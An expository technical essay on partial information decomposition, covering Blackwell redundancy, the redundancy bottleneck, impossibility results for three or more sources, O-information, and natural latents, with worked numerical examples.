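BROJA finds redundancy by subtraction. Kolchinsky's *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, which appeared in 2022, instead starts from a variable that carries the redundant information. The intersection of several sets is the largest set contained in all of them. The paper replaces each set with a variable, its size with the mutual information between that variable and the target, and containment with an order that ranks variables by how informative they are. The redundancy of any number of sources is then

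I∩(X1;…;Xn → Y) = max I(Q;Y), over all Q that rank at or below every Xi.

Using the Blackwell order gives Blackwell redundancy. Suppose Alice sees one of the sources and Bob sees Q. Blackwell redundancy is the most Bob can know about the target without having an advantage over Alice in any decision, whichever source she sees.

A third source only adds another condition on Q. For example, let A, B, C and D be independent fair bits, let the sources be (A,B), (A,C) and (A,D), and let the target be all three sources together. Blackwell redundancy is 1 bit, namely A, while I_min gives 2 bits. If the sources are three independent fair bits and the target is their AND, Blackwell redundancy is 0.138 bits.

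The measure depends on the order, and a stricter order never gives more redundancy. If Q must be a function of every source, the redundancy of the two-input AND gate is zero. If Q only has to be independent of the target given each source, the best choice is Q = X1 OR X2, which carries 0.123 bits. The Blackwell order gives 0.311 bits, because the two inputs have the same relation to the output and either can serve as Q.

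The paper also derives the definition from five axioms. The first three, symmetry, self-redundancy and the inequality in monotonicity, come from Williams and Beer. The fourth says that adding a source leaves the redundancy unchanged if the new source ranks above one already on the list. The fifth, existence, requires that some variable Q ranked below every source carry exactly the redundant amount of information. Someone who wants redundancy to correspond to a variable has good reason to accept existence, but BROJA does not satisfy it.

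### Union information and the sums that no longer hold

Union information is the smallest I(Q;Y) among all Q that rank at or above every source. It equals the smallest I_q(X1,X2;Y) in BROJA. Under BROJA's minimizing q, the pair (X1,X2) ranks at or above each source, so it is an allowed Q. Conversely, given any Q that ranks at or above both sources, we can generate each source from Q with separate noise. The resulting joint distribution preserves each source's joint distribution with the target, and the generated sources have no more information about the target than Q has. Synergy is the total information minus the union information, so it also has the same value as in BROJA.

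Redundancy and union information need separate definitions because neither determines the other. In the earlier example with flips and blanks, the sources supply 0.531 and 0.6 bits and their union is 0.675 bits. BROJA calculates redundancy like the overlap of two sets, by adding the two sources' information and subtracting the union, which gives 0.456 bits. The Blackwell redundancy is 0.398 bits, the most that any variable below both sources in the Blackwell order carries.

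The paper defines unique information as I(Xi;Y) minus the redundancy. It is zero exactly when Xi ranks at or below every other source.

| Target | Redundancy | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Union | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Noisy copy, target (X1,X2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.469 | 0 |

In the last row, redundancy, unique information and synergy add up to 2 bits, but the sources supply only 1.469 bits in total, so these parts cannot be treated as percentages of a whole. Instead, each source's information splits into redundant and unique parts, and the total separately splits into union information and synergy.

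*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* defends giving up the set rule by noting that the dimensions of vector spaces also break it. The comparison offers limited support, because the rule holds for any two subspaces and can fail only with three or more, whereas Blackwell redundancy breaks it with two sources. A better defence is that the set rule leads to contradictions with three or more sources, even under fairly mild assumptions.

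### Copying correlated sources

In the last row of the table, Blackwell redundancy also violates the identity axiom, which would require 0.531 bits. When the target is (X1,X2) and both sources can imitate Q, Q has the same distribution throughout each connected component of the graph that defines Gács-Körner common information. The most informative Q is the component itself, so Blackwell redundancy equals the Gács-Körner value and, like it, drops suddenly to zero when rare errors connect the components.

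The paper gives a geometric explanation of the drop. Each value of a source gives a forecast, which is a point in the space of distributions over the target. Q's forecasts must be weighted averages of X1's forecasts and also of X2's. In the noisy copy, each source has two forecasts, whose weighted averages form a line segment in a three-dimensional space. The two segments coincide when there are no errors, but with even a few errors they cross only at the prior p(y). Q must then always forecast the prior, so it carries no information about the target.

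Such jumps are exceptional. Blackwell redundancy is continuous wherever the forecasts of all the sources, or all but one, span every dimension of the target's distribution. It is always continuous if the target has two values. A copied target has more values than either source, so a jump can happen there.

### Hiding the source

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, turns the definition into a bottleneck problem by treating the identity of the source as a random variable, S. The construction first draws a target value y from p(y) and, independently, a source number s from a chosen distribution ν(s). It then draws z from the distribution of source s given y. Z is thus a reading from a randomly chosen source, and S says which source it came from. Q may depend on Z and S but has no other access to the target. The redundancy bottleneck is

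I_RB(R) = max I(Q;Y|S), subject to I(Q;S|Y) ≤ R.

The objective is the average information that Q provides about the target to someone who knows the source. The constraint limits how many bits Q provides about the source to someone who knows the target.

Suppose X1 is a copy of a fair bit Y and X2 is an unrelated coin flip. If Q repeats the reading, it is a fair bit whichever source the reading came from, so Q alone gives no information about the source. Someone who also knows Y can sometimes identify the source, because a Q that differs from Y must have come from X2. This is why the leakage is conditional on Y.

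With R = 0, the problem gives Blackwell redundancy. Zero leakage means that p(q|y,s) is the same for every s. For each source,

p(q|y,s) = Σ p(q|s,z) p(z|y,s), summed over z,

so the same p(q|y) results from adding noise to each source in turn, and Q ranks below all of them. Conversely, if every source can imitate Q, then each can produce it without revealing which source it was. Since S is independent of Y, a Q with zero leakage is independent of S, and I(Q;Y|S) equals I(Q;Y). The two problems therefore have the same maximum.

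Armstrong points out that this problem differs from the ordinary bottleneck, which penalizes every bit Q keeps about its input. The redundancy bottleneck penalizes only information about which source the input came from. If each source also contained its own irrelevant coin flip, Q could include that flip without penalty.

The construction doesn't use a joint distribution of the sources, and one doesn't have to exist. In Kolchinsky's example, the sources are recordings of one brain region in younger and in older subjects. No subject belongs to both groups, but one can still ask what information the region carries about a stimulus in either group.

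### The curve and the algorithm

I_RB(R) is a concave, non-decreasing function of R. At R = 0 it equals the Blackwell redundancy for any ν, but for R > 0 it depends on ν. At the other end of the curve, Q = Z attains the ν-weighted average of the sources' mutual informations with the target.

To trace it, Kolchinsky maximises I(Q;Y|S) − (1/β) I(Q;S|Y). A small β makes leakage expensive, and a large one makes it cheap. If part of the curve is straight, one β fits many points, and replacing the leakage by its exponential separates them, much as squaring a term does in the ordinary bottleneck. The algorithm has these steps:

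1. Choose a starting p(q|s,z).
2. Use it to compute p(y|q,s), p(q|s,y) and p(q|y).
3. Multiply each p(q|s,z) by exp{Σ p(y|s,z) [β ln p(y|q,s) − ln(p(q|s,y)/p(q|y))]}, with the sum over y.
4. Rescale so that the probabilities for each (s,z) add up to 1, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

Step 3 is algebraically equivalent to the published update. The term with β gives more probability to labels whose forecast resembles the forecast from the reading itself. The other logarithm is positive when source s produces the label more often than the sources do on average for the same y. Such a label would help reveal the source, so the update lowers its probability.

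Like the algorithm for the ordinary bottleneck, this one always converges, but possibly to a suboptimal solution. It cannot start from a Q that does not depend on its input. Kolchinsky suggests several starting points and, when tracing a whole curve, using the solution for one β as the starting point for the next larger β.

The 2022 method finds the exact redundancy by checking every vertex of a polytope, and the number of vertices can grow exponentially. The iterative algorithm avoids checking every vertex and can handle larger systems, but it isn't guaranteed to find the maximum. It also has to list every combination of values, which rules out continuous data and variables with very many values.

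### Four examples

All four of the paper's worked examples give every source the same weight.

| System | Prediction at zero leakage | Largest prediction | Leakage at largest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 copies the target, X2 is a coin flip | 0 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Four noisy copies of one bit | 0 | 0.335 | 0.104 |
| Three sources that each copy two bits | 1 | 2 | 0.459 |

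In the first system, only X1 contributes to the prediction, supplying up to 1 bit, or 0.5 bits averaged over the two sources. If Q flips X1's reading with probability 0.11 and passes on X2's reading unchanged, the average prediction is 0.25 bits and the leakage is 0.137 bits. Q can therefore achieve half of the full prediction with less than half of the full leakage. For AND, the curve is a single point, because the sources have the same relation to the target and there is nothing to leak.

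Prediction and leakage are both averages over sources, so each source has its own curve, and the other two examples use these curves. A source's prediction is I(Q;Y|S=s), which cannot exceed I(Xs;Y). Its leakage is the KL divergence between p(q|y,s) and p(q|y), averaged over y.

The four sources are noisy copies with error rates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The fourth is pure noise, so nothing is redundant across all four. As β rises, the curves of the first three sources are identical until X3 reaches its maximum of 0.278 bits. The curves of X1 and X2 stay identical up to 0.531 bits, which shows that they are the most redundant pair. After X3 reaches its maximum, its leakage falls almost to zero while its prediction stays the same, so the curve of a single source need not be concave or even rise steadily.

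In the last example, the target consists of three independent fair bits, Y1, Y2 and Y3. X1 and X2 are both (Y1,Y2), and X3 is (Y1,Y3). Only Y1 is in all three sources, so the Blackwell redundancy is 1 bit. When the leakage of a single source is about 0.25 bits, X1 and X2 each predict 2 bits but X3 predicts only 1, which again identifies X1 and X2 as the redundant pair.

With n sources there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, but one run of the method gives n curves, so a researcher can look for redundant groups without testing every one. The evidence that this works is still limited, because the examples have at most four sources, where testing every group would be easy, and there is no proof that the curves always reveal the most redundant group.

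The result also depends on ν. In the last example, when Q passes on the full reading, X1 and X2 each leak 0.29 bits and X3 leaks 0.79. X1 and X2 leak less because they both contain Y2, which makes their readings less distinctive. If X3 had weight ½ and the others ¼ each, every source would leak 0.5 bits and predict 2, so X3 would no longer stand out at this end of the curves. Kolchinsky suggests choosing weights to suit the application, for example weighting brain regions by volume. That may be sensible, but the grouping then depends partly on the weights.

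### Small errors and the choice of scale

For every fixed R above zero, I_RB(R) is continuous in all the probabilities. Kolchinsky shows this with the noisy copy and the target (X1,X2). At R = 0.01, I_RB(R) is 1 bit when the sources are identical and falls continuously as errors become more common, while Blackwell redundancy drops to zero as soon as the error probability is above zero.

A simple choice of Q shows why so little leakage is enough. Let Q repeat the bit of whichever source was drawn, so that it always gives 1 bit about the target. Someone who knows the target can tell from Q which source was drawn only when the two bits differ, so with flip probability p the leakage is p bits. I_RB(R) is therefore 1 bit whenever R is at least p, and because the curve is concave, it is at least R/p bits for smaller R. If p is 0.001, allowing 0.001 bits of leakage is enough to recover the whole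 shared bit.

The drawback is that someone has to choose R. For p = 0.1, redundancy rises from 0 to 1 bit as R rises from 0 to 0.1, and the theory doesn't determine which value is right. At the upper end, redundancy exceeds the 0.531 bits of mutual information between the sources. This is possible because Q is a single reading from one source, and the other source might have given a different one. The sources can differ even when Q doesn't reveal which one it came from, as in the earlier AND example.

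The method still needs a target. For two regions of a gas, one could use the pair of regions as the target, but with zero leakage the answer would be the Gács-Körner common function, which is constant for any real gas. Allowing some leakage gives a useful answer, but someone must first choose how much to allow.

### Gaussian variables

The algorithm for discrete variables cannot handle continuous measurements. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* solves the zero-leakage problem for jointly Gaussian sources and targets. In this setting, one source ranks below another exactly when observing it leaves at least as much variance in every direction of the target. The paper proves that the best Q is itself Gaussian, so the search only involves the target's covariance matrix given Q. This search is a convex problem, which is much easier than the discrete one.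 The solver comes within 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) of the optimum, and the paper reports runs with up to a thousand dimensions or sources.

For example, let the target have two independent components of equal variance. X1 leaves a quarter of the variance of the first component and half the variance of the second, and X2 does the reverse. Each source supplies 1.5 bits. The best Q leaves half the variance of each component, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The union leaves a quarter of the variance of each component and is 2 bits, so the set rule holds here.

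The paper applies its method to a controller that keeps a drifting particle in place using a noisy sensor and a memory of earlier readings. The sources are the current reading and the memory's prediction, and the target is the force that the controller applies. Everything the memory supplies is redundant when the sensor is accurate, and everything the current reading supplies is redundant when the sensor is very noisy. At noise levels in between, the controller has to combine the two sources, and synergy reaches 39 per cent of the total information.

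The paper argues that Blackwell redundancy is the only non-trivial measure for any number of Gaussian sources that passes two tests. Redundancy must be zero when two sources observe independent parts of the target, and adding a third source must not increase it. Of the five rivals it considers, four fail the first test and one passes it but fails the second. (Gács-Körner common information would pass both, but the paper excludes it because it is zero for practically all Gaussian sources.)

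A measure can pass these tests and still be too strict. Suppose each source measures one direction of a two-dimensional target and leaves a quarter of the variance in that direction, so each source provides 1 bit about the target. If the directions coincide, the redundancy is 1 bit. If they differ by even one degree, no informative Q ranks below both sources, and the redundancy is zero. BROJA's redundancy is still 0.267 bits at 45 degrees. Allowing a small amount of leakage would remove the jump, but the Gaussian solver computes only the case without leakage.

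## Why no decomposition keeps every desired property with three sources

With two sources, BROJA's atoms are never negative, add up to the total information and satisfy the identity axiom. Rauh and colleagues proved in 2014 that no measure can have all of these properties with three sources. Later proofs use weaker assumptions, and some don't use the identity axiom.

### Three bits in a two-bit target

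Let the sources X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let the third source X3 be their XOR, and let the target Y consist of all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so Y has 2 bits of entropy. This example is called the XOR copy, and it leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. The target is the pair (X1,X2) under other labels, because X3 adds nothing to that pair. The same is true of the other two pairs. The identity axiom therefore sets the redundancy of each pair of sources to their mutual information, which is zero. Adding the remaining source cannot raise it, so the atoms {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} and {1}{2}{3} are all zero.
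2. X1 and the group (X2,X3) have 1 bit of mutual information, because X2 and X3 together determine X1. Applied to these two groups, the identity axiom gives 1 bit of redundancy. The atoms below {1}{23} are zero, so {1}{23} itself is 1 bit. By symmetry, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are also 1 bit each.
3. All three of these atoms lie below {12}{13}{23}, so the redundancy of the three pairs includes them. That redundancy cannot exceed the 2 bits of total information, but the three atoms already add up to 3. The atom {12}{13}{23} must therefore be −1 bit or less.

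In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) trace the excess to synergy. When any one of the three bits is the target and the other two are the sources, the synergy is 1 bit. The three synergies add up to 3 bits, but the whole system has only 2 bits of entropy, because the lattice counts the single constraint linking the three bits under three different labels.

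### What the proof needs

Matthias and colleagues found that the proof works with much weaker assumptions than Rauh and colleagues made. It requires the identity axiom only for pairs of independent single sources, and it doesn't require the inequality in monotonicity.

Their version counts atoms. Each source supplies 1 bit, so the three amounts add up to 3 bits, 1 more than the total. An atom that two single sources supply appears twice in this sum but once in the total, and an atom that only one single source supplies appears once in both. Subtracting the total from the sum therefore gives

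1 = Π({1}{2}) + Π({1}{3}) + Π({2}{3}) + 2 Π({1}{2}{3}) − (all atoms that no single source supplies).

If no atom is negative, at least one of the first four must be positive, so some pair of sources has positive redundancy. This contradicts independent identity, which requires every pair to have zero redundancy. The same conflict arises for any larger number of sources.

The proof also depends on the assumption that relabelling the target's values leaves the atoms unchanged, which the 2014 version used without stating. Matthias and colleagues show that dropping this assumption removes the contradiction. Their decomposition takes the target's components one at a time, has non-negative atoms and satisfies the identity axiom. But its atoms depend on the order in which the components are listed, which is a serious drawback for a measure of information.

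### Conflicts that do not involve identity

Mutual information obeys a chain rule, and we might want redundancy to do the same. For a target with two components, Y = (Y1,Y2), the target chain rule requires the redundancy about Y to equal the redundancy about Y1 plus the redundancy about Y2 given Y1. Matthias and colleagues prove that this rule is incompatible with non-negative atoms and free relabelling, even with two sources.

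Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the target consist of X1 and Z.

- Taking X1 first, X2 supplies nothing about X1, so there is no redundancy about it. Once X1 is known, the source X1 has nothing to add about Z, so there is no redundancy about Z either. The total is 0.
- Taking Z first, neither source alone supplies anything about Z. Once Z is known, either source determines X1, which gives 1 bit of redundancy. The total is 1 bit.

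Allowing negative atoms does not resolve this conflict. The argument relies on only two judgements about redundancy: a source independent of the target shares no information about it with another source, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. A measure that satisfies the target chain rule and does not depend on the order of the components must violate one of these judgements.

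Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, considers a different chain rule, which concerns the sources. Suppose someone already knows X3. There are two natural ways to decompose what X1 and X2 add:

- Start with the 18 atoms for three sources, discard the five that X3 supplies, and regroup the other 13. The atom {1}{23}, for instance, counts as redundancy here, because someone who knows X3 can get it by learning either X1 or X2.
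- Decompose the information from X1 and X2 separately for each value of X3, and average the results.

The two methods always agree exactly when redundancy obeys the source chain rule, which for three sources includes the requirement

I∩({13},{23};Y) = I(X3;Y) + I∩({1},{2};Y|X3).

Gutknecht proves that no decomposition for three or more sources can both satisfy this rule and have only non-negative atoms. In the counterexample, X3 carries no information about the target but determines which of the other two sources copies the target and which is constant.

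For example, let Y and X3 be independent fair bits. When X3 is 0, X1 equals Y and X2 is always 1. When X3 is 1, X1 is always 0 and X2 equals Y. Once X3 is known, either X1 or X2 is constant, so they have no redundancy, and the chain rule makes the left-hand side zero. Without X3, X1 and X2 each provide 0.311 bits about Y but only 0.5 bits together. If no atom is negative, they must share at least 0.123 bits. Adding X3 to both groups cannot remove information they already share, so the left-hand side must be at least 0.123 bits.

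This proof uses neither the identity axiom nor relabelling. Whether the conflict matters depends on how much one values the chain rule. An experimenter who controls for a known variable has good reason to want the two methods to agree, but a measure with a clear meaning in decision problems may be worth keeping even if it violates the chain rule.

### Whether the lattice is at fault

In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), Lyu, Clark and Raviv attribute the impossibility to the lattice rather than the axioms. They compare two systems, each with three 3-bit sources. The target consists of one bit from each source, and each of these bits can also be recovered from the other two sources together. In one system, the three target bits are independent, so the total information is 3 bits. In the other, the third target bit is the XOR of the first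 two, so the total is 2 bits.

They assign each target bit to an atom according to which groups of sources can recover it. Both systems then have 1 bit in each of {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} and none in the other atoms. The atoms have the same values in both systems but the totals differ, so no formula can calculate the total from the atoms. Their 2025 paper had a similar theorem that assumed independent identity, but the 2026 version uses no redundancy axioms.

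The proof does not support their conclusion that the lattice is inadequate whatever axioms one chooses, because it assigns the target bits separately and so ignores the dependence between them in the second system. I_min's atoms always add up to the total, so they must differ between the two systems. The theorem does rule out interpreting the labels to mean that each atom is a set of target bits that certain groups of sources can recover, with no overlap between the sets.

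### Accepting negative atoms

The established measures give up different properties, as the list below from Matthias and colleagues shows. The shared-exclusions measure is the one that gives 0.415 bits of redundancy for the two-bit copy.

| Measure | Atoms never negative | Target chain rule | Independent identity | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | yes | no | no | yes |
| BROJA | yes | no | yes | no |
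| Ince's measure | no | no | yes | yes |
| Finn and Lizier's measure | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shared exclusions | no | yes | no | yes |

The usual defence of negative atoms is that an observation can mislead. The pointwise information log₂[p(y|x)/p(y)] is negative if seeing x makes the true target value y less likely. Its average, the mutual information, is never negative, but one part of the pointwise information can have a negative average.

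Under shared exclusions, XOR with two sources has negative redundancy. Suppose both inputs are 0, so the target is 0. Someone who sees either input can conclude that at least one input is 0. This rules out only the case where both are 1. Of the three equally likely cases that remain, one has a target of 0, so the probability of that target drops from ½ to ⅓, a loss of 0.585 bits. By symmetry, the loss is the same for the other inputs, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. Each input alone gives no information about the target, so each must have +0.585 bits of unique information to cancel the redundancy. This leaves 0.415 bits of the total 1 bit as synergy.

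The explanation is coherent, and the measure splits every atom into an informative part and a misinformative part that are each non-negative. But the measure gives positive unique information to a source that, by itself, does not help with any decision about the target. This would mislead anyone who uses unique information to choose which source to observe.

Even more strangely, when the target is a copy of X1 and X2 is an unrelated coin flip, Finn and Lizier's measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy, so X2 has −1 bit of unique information and the synergy is 1 bit. Ince's measure avoids this by counting a pointwise term only when its sign matches the signs of the information values used to compute it. It gives no redundancy to a source that is independent of the target, but because it also satisfies independent identity, it must have negative atoms with three or more sources.

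### Giving up identity

Without the identity axiom, the XOR copy has several decompositions with no negative atoms. Each of the three pairs of sources determines the target, and the identity column in the table below assumes that the pairs share all 2 bits.

| Atom in the XOR copy | With identity | I_min | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3}, each | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
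| {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12}, each | 1 | 0 | 0.170 |
| {12}{13}{23} | −1 | 1 | 0.245 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the XOR copy, I_min treats three pairwise independent bits as supplying the same bit of information. *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Mages, Anastasiadi and Rohner, 2024) replaces I_min's comparison of information amounts with a Blackwell comparison of the sources for each target value, and its atoms are non-negative for any number of sources. It still gives the same result as I_min for the XOR copy, because the sources are all equally good at distinguishing a given target value from the other three.

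Matthias and colleagues argue that the identity property should not be required, because it deals with a special case and doesn't extend any basic property of mutual information. As with the two-bit copy, this argument is less convincing to someone looking for a variable that the sources share, because no two sources in the XOR copy share one.

### Changing the decomposition

Another option is to drop the requirement that the atoms add up. In the XOR copy, Kolchinsky's Blackwell redundancy is zero for every pair of sources, his union information is 2 bits and there is no synergy. Each source has 1 bit of unique information, but these are not summed in his theory. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information. Their stronger objection is that any information in one source is either available from the other or not, so redundant and unique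 information should add up to that source's total. Kolchinsky's measure satisfies this rule for each source and drops only the requirement that the atoms add up across all sources.

Lyu and colleagues' 2025 paper calculates unique information and synergy without filling in the lattice. For two sources, it replaces X1 with a variable X1′ that has the same relation to the target but is independent of X2 given the target. The unique information of X1 is then I(X1′;Y|X2), which requires no optimisation. For AND, this gives 0.082 bits of redundancy, 0.230 bits unique to each input and 0.270 bits of synergy. The formula for unique information also works when X2 stands for all the other sources together. However, this method loses the link between unique information and decisions, since it assigns unique information to each input of AND even though neither has any advantage over the other.

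*Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2020) uses a different lattice, which has no atoms for redundancy. It divides the total information about the target among groups of sources the way game theory divides a joint profit among partners. If two sources both copy a fair bit, each gets half a bit. This keeps every term non-negative and satisfies a version of identity. But two half-bits from identical sources look the same as two half-bits from unrelated ones, so the method cannot measure how much information about the target the sources share.

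Lyu and colleagues (2026) also decompose the entropy of the sources themselves, for three variables. They keep only the ten labels that contain at least one single source. They set the redundancy of each pair to its mutual information and the redundancy of all three to the Gács-Körner common information. Under their rules, the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are always equal, and the total counts only two of them. For the XOR copy, this gives the correct total of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits.

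The correction works only for three variables, and nobody has proposed one for four or more. The correction can also produce negative atoms. The repeated atom equals the Gács-Körner common information of the three variables minus their co-information. Suppose the variables are three readings of a hidden fair bit, each independently wrong with probability 0.1. The Gács-Körner value is zero and the co-information is 0.229 bits, so each copy of the repeated atom is −0.229 bits.

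The contradiction disappears if we compare the information itself instead of its amount. Each variable partitions the possible outcomes by grouping those for which it has the same value, which is essentially how Shannon ordered variables in the note that Banerjee and Griffith draw on. The XOR copy has four possible outcomes, and each source partitions them into two pairs. Any two sources together separate all four, but the only partition that can be computed from either source alone puts all four in one group. X3 therefore has nothing in common with X1 or with X2, but X1 and X2 together contain all of its information. This describes XOR accurately without requiring any numbers to add up. However, the common part of two partitions is again the Gács-Körner function, so a rare error can destroy it.

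### Summaries that need no target

For many purposes, a few totals are enough. Three of them treat all the variables alike and can be calculated directly from entropies:

- Total correlation, TC = Σ H(Xi) − H(X1,…,Xn), is the number of bits that describing the variables together saves over describing each one separately.
- Dual total correlation, DTC = H(X1,…,Xn) − Σ H(Xi|all the others), is the part of the joint entropy that remains after removing what only one variable contains.
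- O-information, Ω = TC − DTC, is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates.

| System | TC | DTC | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a fair bit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two fair bits and their XOR | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Four copies of a fair bit | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Three fair bits and their XOR | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Dyadic distribution | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Triadic distribution | 3 | 3 | 0 |

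For two variables, TC and DTC both equal the mutual information, so the O-information is zero. For three, the O-information equals the co-information. With four variables, it distinguishes the copies from the XOR system, even though both have the same four-way interaction information. It still measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, and like every combination of entropies, it has the same value for the dyadic and triadic distributions.

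TC and DTC also limit the size of shared variables. If Q is a function of every Xi, then describing the variables separately describes Q n times instead of once, so (n − 1) H(Q) is at most TC. If W is a mediator for all the variables, the other variables add nothing about Xi once W is known, so H(Xi|W) is at most H(Xi|all the others). W must therefore carry at least DTC bits about the system. For three copies of a bit, both limits are 1 bit, and the bit itself meets them exactly. For two bits and their XOR, a common function can have at most half a bit of entropy, and in fact has none. A mediator needs 2 bits, the entropy of the whole system.

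## Natural latents and the measures they rest on

For three copies of a fair bit, the bit is both the largest common function and the smallest mediator. The theory of natural latents is about variables with both properties, and what such a variable implies about other people's models of the same data.

Two models can make exactly the same predictions with very different internal structures, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell credit Quine with popularising. Yet in practice people understand one another's words fairly well. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must mostly work out the possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee this kind of agreement.

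### Two agents with the same predictions

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observed variables, and three assumptions link the models:

1. Alice and Bob split the data into the same two parts, X1 and X2.
2. Both models give X1 and X2 the same joint distribution.
3. In each model, the latent is a mediator, so X1 and X2 are independent given it.

The latents can differ in every other way. Bob's may have more values than Alice's, or include coin flips unrelated to the data.

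A latent L has one mediation error and two redundancy errors:

- I(X1;X2|L) is the dependence between X1 and X2 that L leaves unexplained.
- H(L|X1) and H(L|X2) are the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing only X1 or only X2.

L is a mediator if the first is zero, a redund if the other two are zero, and a natural latent if all three are. If they are merely small, L is an approximate natural latent. (This is the deterministic version. The stochastic version tolerates noise in L and uses I(L;X2|X1) and I(L;X1|X2) as the redundancy errors.)

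### A mediator determines every redund

The central theorem compares two latents, W and Q:

H(Q|W) ≤ I(X1;X2|W) + H(Q|X1) + H(Q|X2).

If W is a mediator and Q is a redund, the right-hand side is zero, so W determines Q. Roughly, both variables contain Q, and W must contain anything that they both contain. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams of Bayesian networks, but it also follows from the chain rule in three steps.

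1. Split the uncertainty about Q given W into a part that X1 removes and a part that it leaves: H(Q|W) = I(Q;X1|W) + H(Q|X1,W). The second part is at most H(Q|X1).
2. Adding X2 to Q cannot reduce what Q reveals about X1, so I(Q;X1|W) is at most I(Q,X2;X1|W), which equals I(X1;X2|W) + I(Q;X1|X2,W).
3. The last term cannot exceed the uncertainty about Q that remains after seeing X2, so it is at most H(Q|X2).

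If Q and W belong to different people's models, neither model determines their joint distribution, but the inequality holds for every joint distribution that agrees with both models.

With more than two observed variables, W determines Q if at least two of them each determine Q and are independent given W. One variable is not enough, because a constant is trivially a mediator for a single variable but determines nothing.

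Every mediator determines every redund. A natural latent L is both, so every mediator determines L, and L determines every redund. L is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund, and any two natural latents determine each other. In the approximate case, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

"Smallest" has a stronger meaning here than in Wyner's definition. There, two mediators can tie for the smallest size without determining each other, as the example with three values showed. When a natural latent exists, every mediator contains it, so such a tie cannot occur.

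### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Alice wants to be sure that her latent L is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator Bob uses. The theorem guarantees this if L is natural.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about it, so X1 is a mediator, and X2 is one for the same reason. Bob could therefore use either as his latent, and Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases. L must then be a function of X1 and also of X2, which makes it a redund. Since L is also a mediator by assumption, it is a natural latent. If Alice accepts up to ε bits of uncertainty about L given Bob's latent, the same argument shows that neither redundancy error can exceed ε.

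The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator matters in this direction. A commenter on the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper pointed out that without it, a constant would meet the guarantee despite carrying no information, because a constant is a function of anything Bob could use.

The converse also depends on letting Bob choose strange latents. Bob could explain one region of a gas by the position of every molecule in another region, which satisfies the assumptions, but few real modellers would do this. If Alice knew that Bob compressed his data, a weaker condition on L might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only when there are no further constraints.

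For translation in one direction, each side's latent needs to satisfy only half of the conditions. Another commenter suggested applying this to a case where an AI's latent is a mediator and a person's is a redund. The person could then, in principle, work out the variable they care about from the AI's latent without seeing the observations. The commenter added that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

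The theorem also guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. The function may be hard to find or compute, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Two batches of coin flips

The worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips, W is the bias and Q is the median of the first batch.

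The flips are independent given the bias, so W is an exact mediator. The first batch determines Q. The second batch nearly does, and an exact calculation gives H(Q|X2) = 0.058 bits. Almost all of this remaining uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the two medians may well differ.

If we use the larger redundancy error for both batches, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias by 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the errors is zero, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

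However, the median is not a natural latent, because it accounts for only 0.94 of the about 3.9 bits of mutual information between the two batches. A finer label improves mediation but worsens redundancy. If Carol instead notes which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's proportion of heads, the unexplained dependence falls from about 2.9 bits to 1 bit, but the redundancy error with respect to the second batch rises to about 0.44 bits.

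### When natural latents exist

Wentworth and Lorell describe an exact natural latent as the value of a deterministic constraint between X1 and X2, where X1 and X2 are independent given that value.

If every pair of values can occur, the only common function is a constant, and a constant is a mediator only if X1 and X2 are independent. The inputs of XOR, AND and the two-bit copy are independent, so a constant is an exact but uninformative natural latent for them. The natural latent in the shared bit is S, and the noisy copy has none.

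Wentworth and Lorell's realistic examples of natural latents are all approximate. Besides temperature, they mention processes in which some features last much longer than others. Suppose a ball bounces around in one of two sealed rooms. After a long time, its position within the room barely depends on where it started, but it is still in the same room. Which room the ball is in is a natural latent between its first and last positions.

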